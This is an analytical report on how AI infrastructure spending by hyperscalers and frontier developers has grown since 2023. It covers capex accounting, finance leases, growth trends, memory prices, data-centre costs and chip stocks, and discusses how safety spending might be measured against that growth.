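# AI infrastructure spending and safety spending since 2023

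## What counts as infrastructure spending and as safety spending

AI infrastructure is the stock of data centres, chips and networks on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. AI safety is the work of preventing those models from doing harm, whether people misuse them or the models act in ways their makers did not intend. Companies paid for both before 2023, but the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, set off a building boom. Sales of AI chips by Nvidia, the main supplier, rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry.

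Five American companies, known as hyperscalers, build most AI infrastructure: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The most capable models come from a partly different group, the frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. Some leaders of these companies also warn about the technology they are building. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for slower development at the frontier. Such warnings raise the question of whether safety spending has risen along with infrastructure spending.

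Infrastructure spending is much better documented than safety spending. Companies listed in the United States must report their capital spending every quarter under well-established accounting rules. No company has to report a safety budget, and the few that publish a figure choose their own definition of safety spending.

### Capital expenditure, leases and depreciation

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. In an AI data centre, most of this spending goes on electronics. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that works on such projects, puts the cost per megawatt of capacity at $8 million to $14 million for the shell, and $21 million to $31 million with chips and servers included.

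A company that buys servers outright pays the full price at once, and the payment counts as cash capex. It can also acquire them through a finance lease, a long lease that accountants treat much like a purchase with borrowed money. The company gets full use of the servers immediately, but little cash changes hands at signing, according to Epoch AI. Cash capex therefore understates how much new capacity the company has acquired. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. Its payments count as running costs, and most capex totals leave it out.

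Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life when profit is calculated. The main technology in a data centre typically has a useful life of four to six years, according to Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). If a company buys $6 billion of servers that last five years, it spends $6 billion now but deducts only $1.2 billion a year from its profits. It can therefore report record profits while running short of free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus cash capex. Epoch AI found this pattern in the hyperscalers' filings up to early 2026. All five were increasingly profitable, but their combined cash capex was growing about three times as fast as the cash coming in.

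Companies define "capital expenditure" differently on their earnings calls, so two careful reports can give different totals for the same company. Epoch AI explains in the notes to its data series that Microsoft includes finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, Meta includes repayments on its finance leases, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash spending. Epoch's series adds new finance leases to cash capital expenditure for all five companies it covers.

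Including finance leases can raise the total substantially. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review of cloud companies' spending, puts Microsoft's 2025 spending at $118 billion, including $29 billion through finance leases. A cash-only count would give roughly $89 billion. FactSet (2026) points to the same difference in counting as the reason Microsoft's guidance is higher than analysts' estimates. Annual figures are also harder to compare because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

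Not all capex is for AI. Amazon spent $134.7 billion in 2025, but Platformonomics attributes only $96.5 billion to its cloud business. Much of the rest went on things like warehouses and trucks. None of the five companies discloses exactly how much of its capex goes to AI.

Some AI construction never enters these totals. Meta's data centres in Louisiana belong to a separate venture in which Meta holds 20%, and Meta will record its rent as an operating cost. According to Moody's, the leases start in 2029 and cost about $12.3 billion for the first four years, with options to extend to 20 years. The terms also include a guarantee to the owners that applies if Meta leaves early and the site has lost value. These leases are a commitment, meaning a contract to buy or rent in future years, which becomes spending only as the payments fall due. More than two-thirds of the future lease payments that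 the five hyperscalers had promised by the end of 2025 were for leases that had not yet begun.

### Rented machines and double counting

Cloud partners own almost all of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The two companies mostly pay rent, which is an operating cost, and much of it goes to companies whose capex already includes the machines.

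An invented example shows the effect of adding the two together. A cloud company builds a 400-megawatt data centre for $10 billion. The building, power supply and cooling cost $4 billion and last 20 years. The chips and servers cost $6 billion and last five years. From the second year, an AI developer rents the whole site on a five-year contract for $3 billion a year.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
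|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's capex | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Cloud company's depreciation | $0 | $1.4 billion | $7 billion |
| Developer's compute bill | $0 | $3 billion | $15 billion |

Adding the cloud company's $10 billion of capex to the developer's $15 billion bill for computing power ("compute") gives $25 billion, which counts the data centre twice. The cloud company uses the developer's rent to recover its $10 billion, cover electricity and staff, and make a profit. The $10 billion measures how much the industry has built, while the $15 billion measures what the developer paid for compute. Adding a single company's depreciation to its capex would also count the same spending twice.

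News reports may also give other figures for the same site. When the developer signs, they may report a $15 billion deal, though no money has moved. If the cloud company takes the servers on a finance lease, its cash capex in the first year is about $4 billion, while the broader measure still gives $10 billion. Real cases are more complicated because Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it compute, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes. Money they invest can therefore return to them as payment for compute.

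However, a developer's bill may include some spending that is not part of hyperscaler capex. Anthropic also has contracts with smaller cloud companies such as Lambda and Nscale, and five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Broadcom is not one of the five hyperscalers, so machines it leases directly to Anthropic may be missing from their capex.

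The developers' bills are not quite comparable because the companies treat sales through cloud providers differently. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the treatment of such sales could change its figures for the two companies' compute by 10% to 25%.

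### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers use compute mainly for training, experiments, and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model, often on thousands of linked chips. Experiments are everything researchers run to find out what to train and how, including small trial models, tests of new methods, and failed runs. Inference is running a finished model, such as to answer a customer's question.

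Inference also happens inside the company, where staff use models to write code and AI agents carry out research tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic counts inference for paying customers as a cost of revenue, and records training, research and internal use mostly under research and development. The term "research compute" covers this second group.

Categories of compute use overlap. Some training methods have a model produce large numbers of attempts at a task and then learn from the good ones, so much of the training consists of inference. Customers' conversations can also become training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish regular breakdowns of their compute, with a separate category for such conversations. The hardware alone does not determine the category, since a company can move many of the same chips from one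 use to another. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

A company's capex is therefore a poor guide to what it spends on training. Google's data centres also serve search, YouTube and outside cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to select advertisements and posts for people's feeds. Epoch AI estimated that the five frontier developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and part of that is used for customer inference. A chip counted in one year's capex may also be used for the next five years, first for training and later for serving customers.

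### Which activities count as safety

There is no agreed list of safety work, but most people in the field use "safety research" to mean alignment research, interpretability research and dangerous-capability tests. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their makers intend. Interpretability research studies how a model works internally, partly to detect bad behaviour that its answers do not reveal. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Research* page lists a team for each of these.

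Other activities are closer to operations. Misuse filters are programs, often small AI models, that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Monitoring means watching what AI agents do. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic uses one system to check each action by its internal agents before it takes effect and another to review records afterwards. Security means protecting the models from theft and sabotage. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy work under four separate headings.

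Most of these measures also help the business, so people dispute whether they count as safety spending. Security is the clearest example, because a company with no interest in safety would still pay to stop a rival from copying a model that cost billions. Filters keep a product acceptable to corporate customers and regulators. They also run on customers' traffic, so their cost rises with sales even if the company gives safety no higher priority.

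Alignment research is harder to classify because it can also improve products. Researchers who worried about alignment did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly. The technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Capability tests and interpretability have less obvious commercial value, although both can help a company improve its next model.

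Measuring this spending requires a rule for work that advances both safety and capability. In a measurement published in September 2026, Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced both equally, which makes the result conservative, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Dean and Larsen are stricter, counting any work that makes models at all more capable as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Presumably, Anthropic would count a project that is nine parts safety and one part capability as safety work, while Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work.

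In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count some harmless work as capabilities rather than exempt real capabilities work. They want to limit the compute that companies may use to make AI more capable, and a company under such a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel its work as safety. Their preference seems right for a limit. As a measure of safety spending, the same rule gives figures that are too low where it counts safety work as capabilities. It may also inflate them, because the "non-capabilities" group can include narrow product development, which is not safety work.

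The choice of categories can matter as much as the rule. Dean and Larsen give a made-up disclosure in which misuse filters use 4% of all compute and non-capabilities research uses another 4%. Counting the filters as safety work doubles the safety share from 4% to 8%.

The share of a lab's resources that goes to safety also depends on whether it is measured in compute, staff or money. Anthropic made compute allocation one of three public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but some safety research depends more on people than on chips and usually needs far less compute than a large training run. A lab could put a few per cent of its research compute into safety and a much larger share of its staff. Converting one share into another requires knowing what each project costs.

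### What "in proportion" means

Safety spending grows in proportion to a total when its share of that total stays constant. Suppose the developer in the invented example spends $3 billion a year on compute, with $1 billion for serving customers and $2 billion for research, including $100 million for safety. Safety's share is then 5% of research compute, or 3.3% of all compute. If research compute doubles to $4 billion, safety spending has to reach $200 million to keep its 5% share. If it reaches only $150 million, the company can truthfully report that safety spending rose by half, even though safety's share of research compute fell to 3.75%.

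A constant share shows that safety spending has grown as fast as the total, but it doesn't show that the share was adequate to begin with. A company that kept safety at 0.1% of research compute for ten years would pass this test.

Whether safety spending has kept pace also depends on which infrastructure total it is compared with. OpenAI's reported bill for cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, a factor of about 2.4, according to Epoch AI, while the hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70%. A safety budget that doubled that year would have grown faster than the capex but more slowly than OpenAI's bill. For safety research inside a developer, the closest comparison is the developer's own research compute, since managers could move the same chips between safety and other research. Hyperscaler capex is a looser comparison because it also covers warehouses, advertising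 systems and computers that other companies rent.

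## Capital spending by the five largest data-centre builders, 2022 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $156 billion on property and equipment in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By October 2026, their forecasts to investors totalled $720–740 billion for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Oracle spends the least of the five, but its spending has grown fastest.

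Capital expenditure in billions of dollars:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026, reported | Full year 2026, October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 84 | 135 | 179 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 92 | 132 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 86 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 118 | about 170 |
| Four companies | 156 | 155 | 251 | 416 | 515 | 720–740 |
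| Oracle | 7 | 7 | 11 | 35 | – | about 92.5 (year to May 2027) |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The 2023 to 2025 figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are based on Platformonomics, Charles Fitzgerald's site, which counts finance leases as well as cash. The site gives amounts for 2025 and growth rates for earlier years, so most of the 2023 and 2024 figures are calculated from those rates. The 2022 figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from their annual reports, and Microsoft's is calculated from its 45% growth in 2023. Oracle's figures up to 2025 are cash spending from its quarterly filings, for years ending in November. Its 2026 figure is the midpoint of its guidance for a financial year that ends five months after the other companies' years, as listed in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a comparison by the German site aktiencheck.de.

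The boom does not show in the 2023 total, which was slightly lower than the 2022 total. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner at the time, was already spending much more, but Meta and Amazon cut their spending. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had never reduced its capital spending before. Alphabet did not speed up its building until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. All four then increased their spending sharply, and their combined total rose by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025.

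Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* found that the capex of all five hyperscalers grew more than twice as fast as their revenue between 2021 and mid-2026. In 2025, Meta's capex equalled 44% of its revenue and Microsoft's 39%, both records.

### Quarterly results and guidance for 2026

In January 2026 the four companies' guidance added up to a little over $640 billion. By April it was $695–725 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the July instalment of Fitzgerald's series. Most of the rise came from Microsoft, which had given no figure for the calendar year in January. Fitzgerald had assumed $140 billion, and Microsoft then announced $190 billion.

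Wall Street analysts were further off: their average forecast for 2026 capital spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026).

In July Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion and Alphabet raised its guidance by $15 billion. Microsoft lowered its guidance from $190 billion to $175 billion, but CFO Dive traces the drop to an accounting change. Microsoft now assumes its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. American accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capex even though it still pays for the buildings.

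A further $5 billion cut in October was real but small. Fitzgerald said other companies were late in delivering capacity to Microsoft. Under the accounting Microsoft used in April, the October guidance for the four companies would have been about $735–755 billion.

Spending set a record in the second quarter and another in the third. The table's last column is the amount left for the fourth quarter if each company meets its October guidance.

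| Billions of dollars | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45.6 | 54.8 | 78.7 | about 41 |
| Alphabet | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 63–73 |
| Meta | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 | about 52 |
| Four companies | 133 | 172 | 210 | 205–225 |

The total grew 84% year on year in the third quarter, up from 77% in the second. Microsoft has confirmed that it expects to spend over $50 billion in the last three months of the year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

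Taken literally, Amazon's guidance means that spending will fall by almost half from one quarter to the next, which is odd for a company that also promises to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The guidance covers only cash spending, while the quarterly figures include finance leases, but Amazon has too few of these to explain the drop. Perhaps a lot of bills fell due in the third quarter, but if not, Amazon will probably spend more than its guidance.

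### The 70% trend

Epoch AI has fitted a growth curve to the capital spending of all five hyperscalers. Its quarterly totals combine cash spending and new finance leases, and come from machine-readable data in the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Epoch estimates some of the lease figures. Meta does not use the tag for new finance leases, so Epoch infers them from changes in the total value of Meta's leased assets. For Oracle, Epoch calculates new finance leases from the balance of leased assets and their amortisation, and assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. Epoch warns that these approximations may miss some leases. The series also excludes operating leases, so it understates how much capacity the companies are adding.

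The curve starts in the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and has the form

capex = A × (1 + g)^t

where t is the time in years since the start, A is the level at the start, and g is the annual growth rate. On a logarithmic scale this curve is a straight line. Epoch chose the line that best fits the 11 quarters up to the end of 2025, using ordinary least squares. This gave a growth rate of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch often rounds it to 70%.

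The time needed to double follows from the growth rate:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) = 0.693 ÷ ln 1.70 = 0.693 ÷ 0.531 = 1.31 years

That is about 16 months. At 78% a year it would be 14 months.

The confidence interval is narrow because the 11 points lie close to the line. It is little guide to whether the growth will last, and it does not account for the choice of starting point, which makes a large difference. Epoch's curve begins near the bottom of the 2023 dip. Annual spending by the four largest spenders grew by an average of 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, but by 39% a year from 2022 to 2025. The 70% figure measures growth once the boom was under way. The lower rate is a better measure of growth since ChatGPT appeared. A simpler measure is the ratio of the annual totals, as the four companies plan to spend 4.7 times as much in 2026 as they did in 2022.

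The trend has so far been a good forecast of spending. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, 0.6% more than projected (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). However, a single quarter is fairly easy to forecast when most of the companies have just published their plans for the year.

Spending in the third quarter was above the trend. Growth of 72% a year is 14.5% a quarter, so starting from $155.1 billion in the first quarter, the trend gives about $178 billion for the second, $203 billion for the third and $233 billion for the fourth. These add up to Epoch's projection of $770 billion for the year. But the four largest companies alone spent $210 billion in the third quarter, more than the trend gives for all five. Epoch's first-quarter total was $23 billion higher than Fitzgerald's because it included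 Oracle and counted spending differently. A similar gap in the third quarter would put spending about 15% above the trend.

This growth was faster than expected. When Epoch AI published the trend in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars*, it noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth in 2026.

Forecasts for 2027 are again below the trend, which would put the five companies' spending at about $1.3 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan expected more than $1.1 trillion. Bank of America's estimate is up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The companies have not yet given totals, though Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a trillion dollars.

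### Why published totals for 2025 differ

Published totals for 2025 range from about $410 billion to "nearly half a trillion dollars". They differ because the sources include different companies and leases.

Tom's Hardware, citing a Financial Times count, puts capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion, while Platformonomics puts it at $416 billion. The difference seems to come from Amazon's figure. Amazon reported operating cash flow of $139.5 billion and free cash flow of $11.2 billion for 2025, which implies capex of $128.3 billion, net of incentives and proceeds from equipment sales and excluding finance leases. Platformonomics uses $134.7 billion for Amazon. Replacing that with $128.3 billion lowers its four-company total to about $410 billion.

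There are at least two more figures for Amazon's capital spending in 2025. Its finance leases came to $2.9 billion, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, so its cash spending before any deductions was about $131.8 billion. Amazon also received $10 billion more equipment than it paid for that year, and its broadest measure, which includes such equipment, comes to $142.4 billion. All four figures are correct, and the highest is 11% above the lowest.

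Microsoft's leases matter more. Leaving out its $29 billion of finance leases would bring the $410 billion total down to about $380 billion.

Epoch's total is higher mainly because it includes Oracle. Adding Oracle's $35 billion of cash spending to the Platformonomics figure gives about $451 billion. Epoch's trend gives almost the same amount ($770 billion divided by 1.72 is $448 billion). "Nearly half a trillion" therefore seems to be rounded up from roughly $450 billion.

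### How much of the spending is for AI

No hyperscaler discloses how much of its capital spending goes to AI, so outsiders estimate it, most often at about three-quarters of the total. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put AI's share of the five companies' 2026 spending at roughly 75%, or $450 billion, when forecasts for the total were still around $600 billion.

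A crude check is to count all spending above the 2022 level as AI spending. For the four largest companies, this gives $260 billion in 2025, or 62% of the total, and about $574 billion in 2026, or 79%. This method could overstate AI spending, because ordinary cloud computing would have needed more servers by now even without the AI boom. It could also understate it, because the companies were already buying AI chips in 2022 and may since have shifted some spending from ordinary servers and warehouses to AI.

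The filings show what kinds of assets the companies bought. Epoch AI analysed Microsoft's accounts for the second half of 2025, when the original cost of the property and equipment the company owned rose by $68 billion. Servers and other IT equipment made up 57% of the increase and buildings 39%. The increase is net of equipment that Microsoft retired, so it mainly reflects new capacity rather than replacement of old machines.

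Subtracting retirements also makes the IT share look too small, because most of what Microsoft retires is servers. Epoch's figures imply that Microsoft retired about $13 billion of assets and bought about $81 billion. If everything retired was IT equipment, such equipment made up about $52 billion of the purchases, or 64%. Microsoft (2026) similarly reported on its April 2026 earnings call that roughly two-thirds of capital spending went on short-lived assets, primarily graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work) and ordinary processors.

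Three months later the proportion was the same, but Microsoft (2026) added that customers increasingly combine AI with other computing. An AI agent that searches a database or runs a program also uses ordinary servers. Whether those servers count as AI infrastructure depends on the definition, so an AI share would be hard to calculate even for a company that wanted to publish one.

Alphabet's split looks similar. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. In the second quarter, the split was 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment. Because Alphabet moved networking equipment from one category to the other, the two quarters do not show a shift towards servers. The split also does not separate the machines that run its Gemini AI models from those for search and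 YouTube.

Amazon is the only one of the four largest spenders with a big business outside computing, and it reports how much property and equipment each part of the company adds. These figures, from Amazon's *Segment Information*, use its broadest measure of spending:

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24.8 | 53.3 | 96.5 |
| Retail (North America and international) | 21.7 | 31.0 | 43.5 |
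| Corporate | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 48.3 | 85.8 | 142.4 |
| AWS share | 51% | 62% | 68% |

Platformonomics puts AWS's share of Amazon's 2025 capital spending slightly higher, at 72%, but the AWS figure it uses includes equipment not yet paid for, while Amazon's total does not.

AWS accounted for 76% of the growth in Amazon's capital spending between 2023 and 2025. Retail spending also doubled. It includes the servers that run Amazon's shopping site as well as warehouses and vehicles, because Amazon divides the cost of its servers according to which business uses them.

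According to Amazon's annual report, the original cost of its servers and networking equipment rose by $59 billion in 2025, out of a total increase of $140 billion. Another $32 billion was land and buildings, and $25 billion was construction still in progress, much of which is presumably data centres. Amazon has attributed most of its extra spending in 2025 to AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects most of the $220 billion for 2026 to go to AI too, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

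An estimate of three-quarters therefore looks reasonable for 2026, and somewhat less for 2025. Both estimates are rough, because the filings are also consistent with figures ten percentage points higher or lower.

### How much of the 2026 growth is higher prices

A large part of the 2026 increase came from higher prices for the same components, mainly memory. AI servers need DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on; high-bandwidth memory, a stacked form of DRAM that sits beside the AI chip; and flash storage. Demand from data centres has exceeded supply, and prices have risen sharply. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecast a further rise of about 270% in 2026.

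Amazon attributed the $20 billion it added to its guidance in July to memory costs. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its 2026 budget to higher component prices, according to Tom's Hardware. Meta raised its guidance in April, citing component prices and extra data-centre costs, as Gerut (2026) reported. Alphabet's stated reason in July was that it was receiving new capacity sooner than planned.

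The amounts from Amazon and Microsoft total $45 billion. With those amounts included, the two companies planned to spend about $157 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, so higher prices explain at least 29% of the planned increase. The share is probably larger, since Amazon's original $200 billion may already have allowed for some inflation.

An outside estimate is close to that. In February, analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected the largest hyperscalers to spend $237 billion on memory in 2026, up from $107 billion in 2025. Of that $130 billion increase, $98 billion would come from higher prices alone, according to Briefly's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*. RBC attributed about 45% of all capex growth to memory, so higher memory prices would account for about a third of total capex growth.

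The four companies' 2026 guidance is 75% higher than their 2025 spending. Without the $98 billion that RBC attributes to higher prices, the guidance is about $632 billion, an increase of 52%. Prices kept rising after RBC made its estimate. If the price effect has since reached $150 billion, underlying growth is about 39%.

Estimates of memory's share of capex vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 30% for 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Deloitte also cites roughly 30% for 2026, rising to 36% in 2027, and notes that the growth in memory sales comes mostly from higher prices, since shipments have risen little. TrendForce's estimates are much higher, at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

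TrendForce's figure for 2027 is hard to believe. TrendForce expects cloud companies' total capex to grow by 50% that year. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 on memory and $48 on everything else. Combined spending on processors, buildings, power and cooling would have to fall by about 9% during a construction boom. Memory would also take a larger share of capex than Alphabet now spends on all its servers and networking equipment. TrendForce itself suggests that companies might respond by putting less memory in each system, which would reduce the share. The estimates of around 30% for 2026 fit better with what the companies report.

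AI chips are getting more expensive too, partly because they contain so much memory. SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 chip to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026. TrendForce thinks higher memory costs will let Nvidia and other suppliers justify charging more. If they do, the cloud companies would have to increase their budgets again to buy as many chips as they had planned.

Memory was a small part of capex in 2023 and 2024, so growth in those years mostly meant more buildings and machines. In 2026, growth also reflects higher memory prices. Spending has run ahead of the 70% trend this year, but it would probably have fallen behind without the price rise.

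## From capital spending to chips and training clusters

### What a gigawatt costs

Cloud companies increasingly describe new capacity in gigawatts of electric power, because power is harder to get than servers. One gigawatt could power about 750,000 American homes. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $25 billion to $30 billion to build, excluding custom chips such as Google's and Amazon's.

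Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives a higher figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment. Servers and networking make up $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works the other $12 billion. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% to the power needed, so the cost per gigawatt of total facility power is only about $30 billion.

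A difference in units also explains an apparent fall in Epoch's own estimate, which had hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, a measure that excludes some of the other IT equipment. Epoch assumes that a gigawatt of server power needs 1.14 gigawatts of IT power, so this is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

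The brokerage Bernstein breaks down the non-computing part further, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Mechanical and electrical systems make up almost a third of the total. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%.

Electricity itself is a small part of the cost of running a site. Epoch AI modelled a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power, owned by an American hyperscaler. The model assumes that the machines use 71% of their maximum power on average, that overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

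1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $590 million a year

The total annual cost in the model is $8.5 billion, so electricity makes up about 7%. Most of the rest is the cost of the servers, spread over their useful life. If they last only three years, the total rises to about $13 billion. A company with chips it cannot yet power therefore has good reason to pay well above the normal price for electricity.

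The estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt fits the spending totals fairly well. In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which would have cost about $600 billion at that price. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, which would put the worldwide cost at about $1.3 trillion. The four largest hyperscalers had capital spending of $1.18 trillion from the start of 2024 to September 2026, though some of that was not for AI. This is a rough check, because the 90% confidence interval for Epoch's coverage runs from 30% to 79%.

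### The stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip suppliers had sold AI chips with the same combined peak speed as about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. The H100 was the most common chip in large AI systems in 2024, and analysts use "H100-equivalents" to add up different chips. The conversion uses each chip's advertised peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, but actual performance depends on the task.

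The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were less than a year old. Not all of them were running. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

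Epoch AI calculated from its estimates of chip purchases that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world total. Owners outside the five include smaller cloud companies, xAI and Chinese firms.

Compute has grown faster than spending because each generation of chips does more work per dollar. The relationship is:

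growth in new compute = growth in spending on AI chips × improvement in compute per dollar

Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. With spending up 70%, new compute should have grown by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2, but 2025 added 2.7 times as much compute as 2024.

A shift within the budgets from warehouses and ordinary servers to AI chips could explain the gap. Spending on AI chips would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.1 to account for the whole increase. That is plausible, since the four largest hyperscalers' spending in excess of its 2022 level grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2025. Alternatively, chips may have improved by more than 30% that year.

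Higher memory prices are holding down growth in new compute in 2026. If spending would have grown by only 52% at constant prices, as the RBC figures suggest, the same calculation has new compute growing by a factor of about 2.0, before counting any further shift in spending towards AI.

### How fast the largest clusters have grown

Training a frontier model requires many chips in one place, or at least closely linked, so the size of the largest clusters matters as well as the total stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. The data came mostly from company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and Epoch's records of notable AI models.

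To measure growth at the top, they fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× | 18 months |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× | 18 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× | 13 months |
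| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× | 12 months |

More chips and better chips contributed about equally to the growth in speed. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, so compute per dollar improved by about 32% a year, close to the 30% for chips in general.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and Google publishes little about its own chips. The confidence intervals don't account for missing systems. The cost figures are even rougher, and the researchers expect one in ten to be wrong by more than a factor of three.

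Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as their leading systems grew by 2.7 times a year and those of governments and universities by 1.9 times. Throughout the period, the largest industry systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Owning a giant cluster is therefore weak evidence that a company is using all of it to train one model.

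Building has since continued at least as fast. Epoch AI tracked the record for the largest data centre from August 2024 to May 2026, and Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all held it during that time. Computing capacity at the record site grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In late November 2026 the record was 1.475 million H100-equivalents, almost 15 times the 100,000 of September 2024 and in line with that trend.

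This is only weak evidence of an acceleration from 2.5 times a year. Epoch's trend is based on ten observations, and when Epoch varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The two studies also measure different things, since Epoch follows only the largest site and uses 8-bit rather than 16-bit speed. In addition, a data centre's owner may divide it among several jobs or customers rather than use it as one training cluster.

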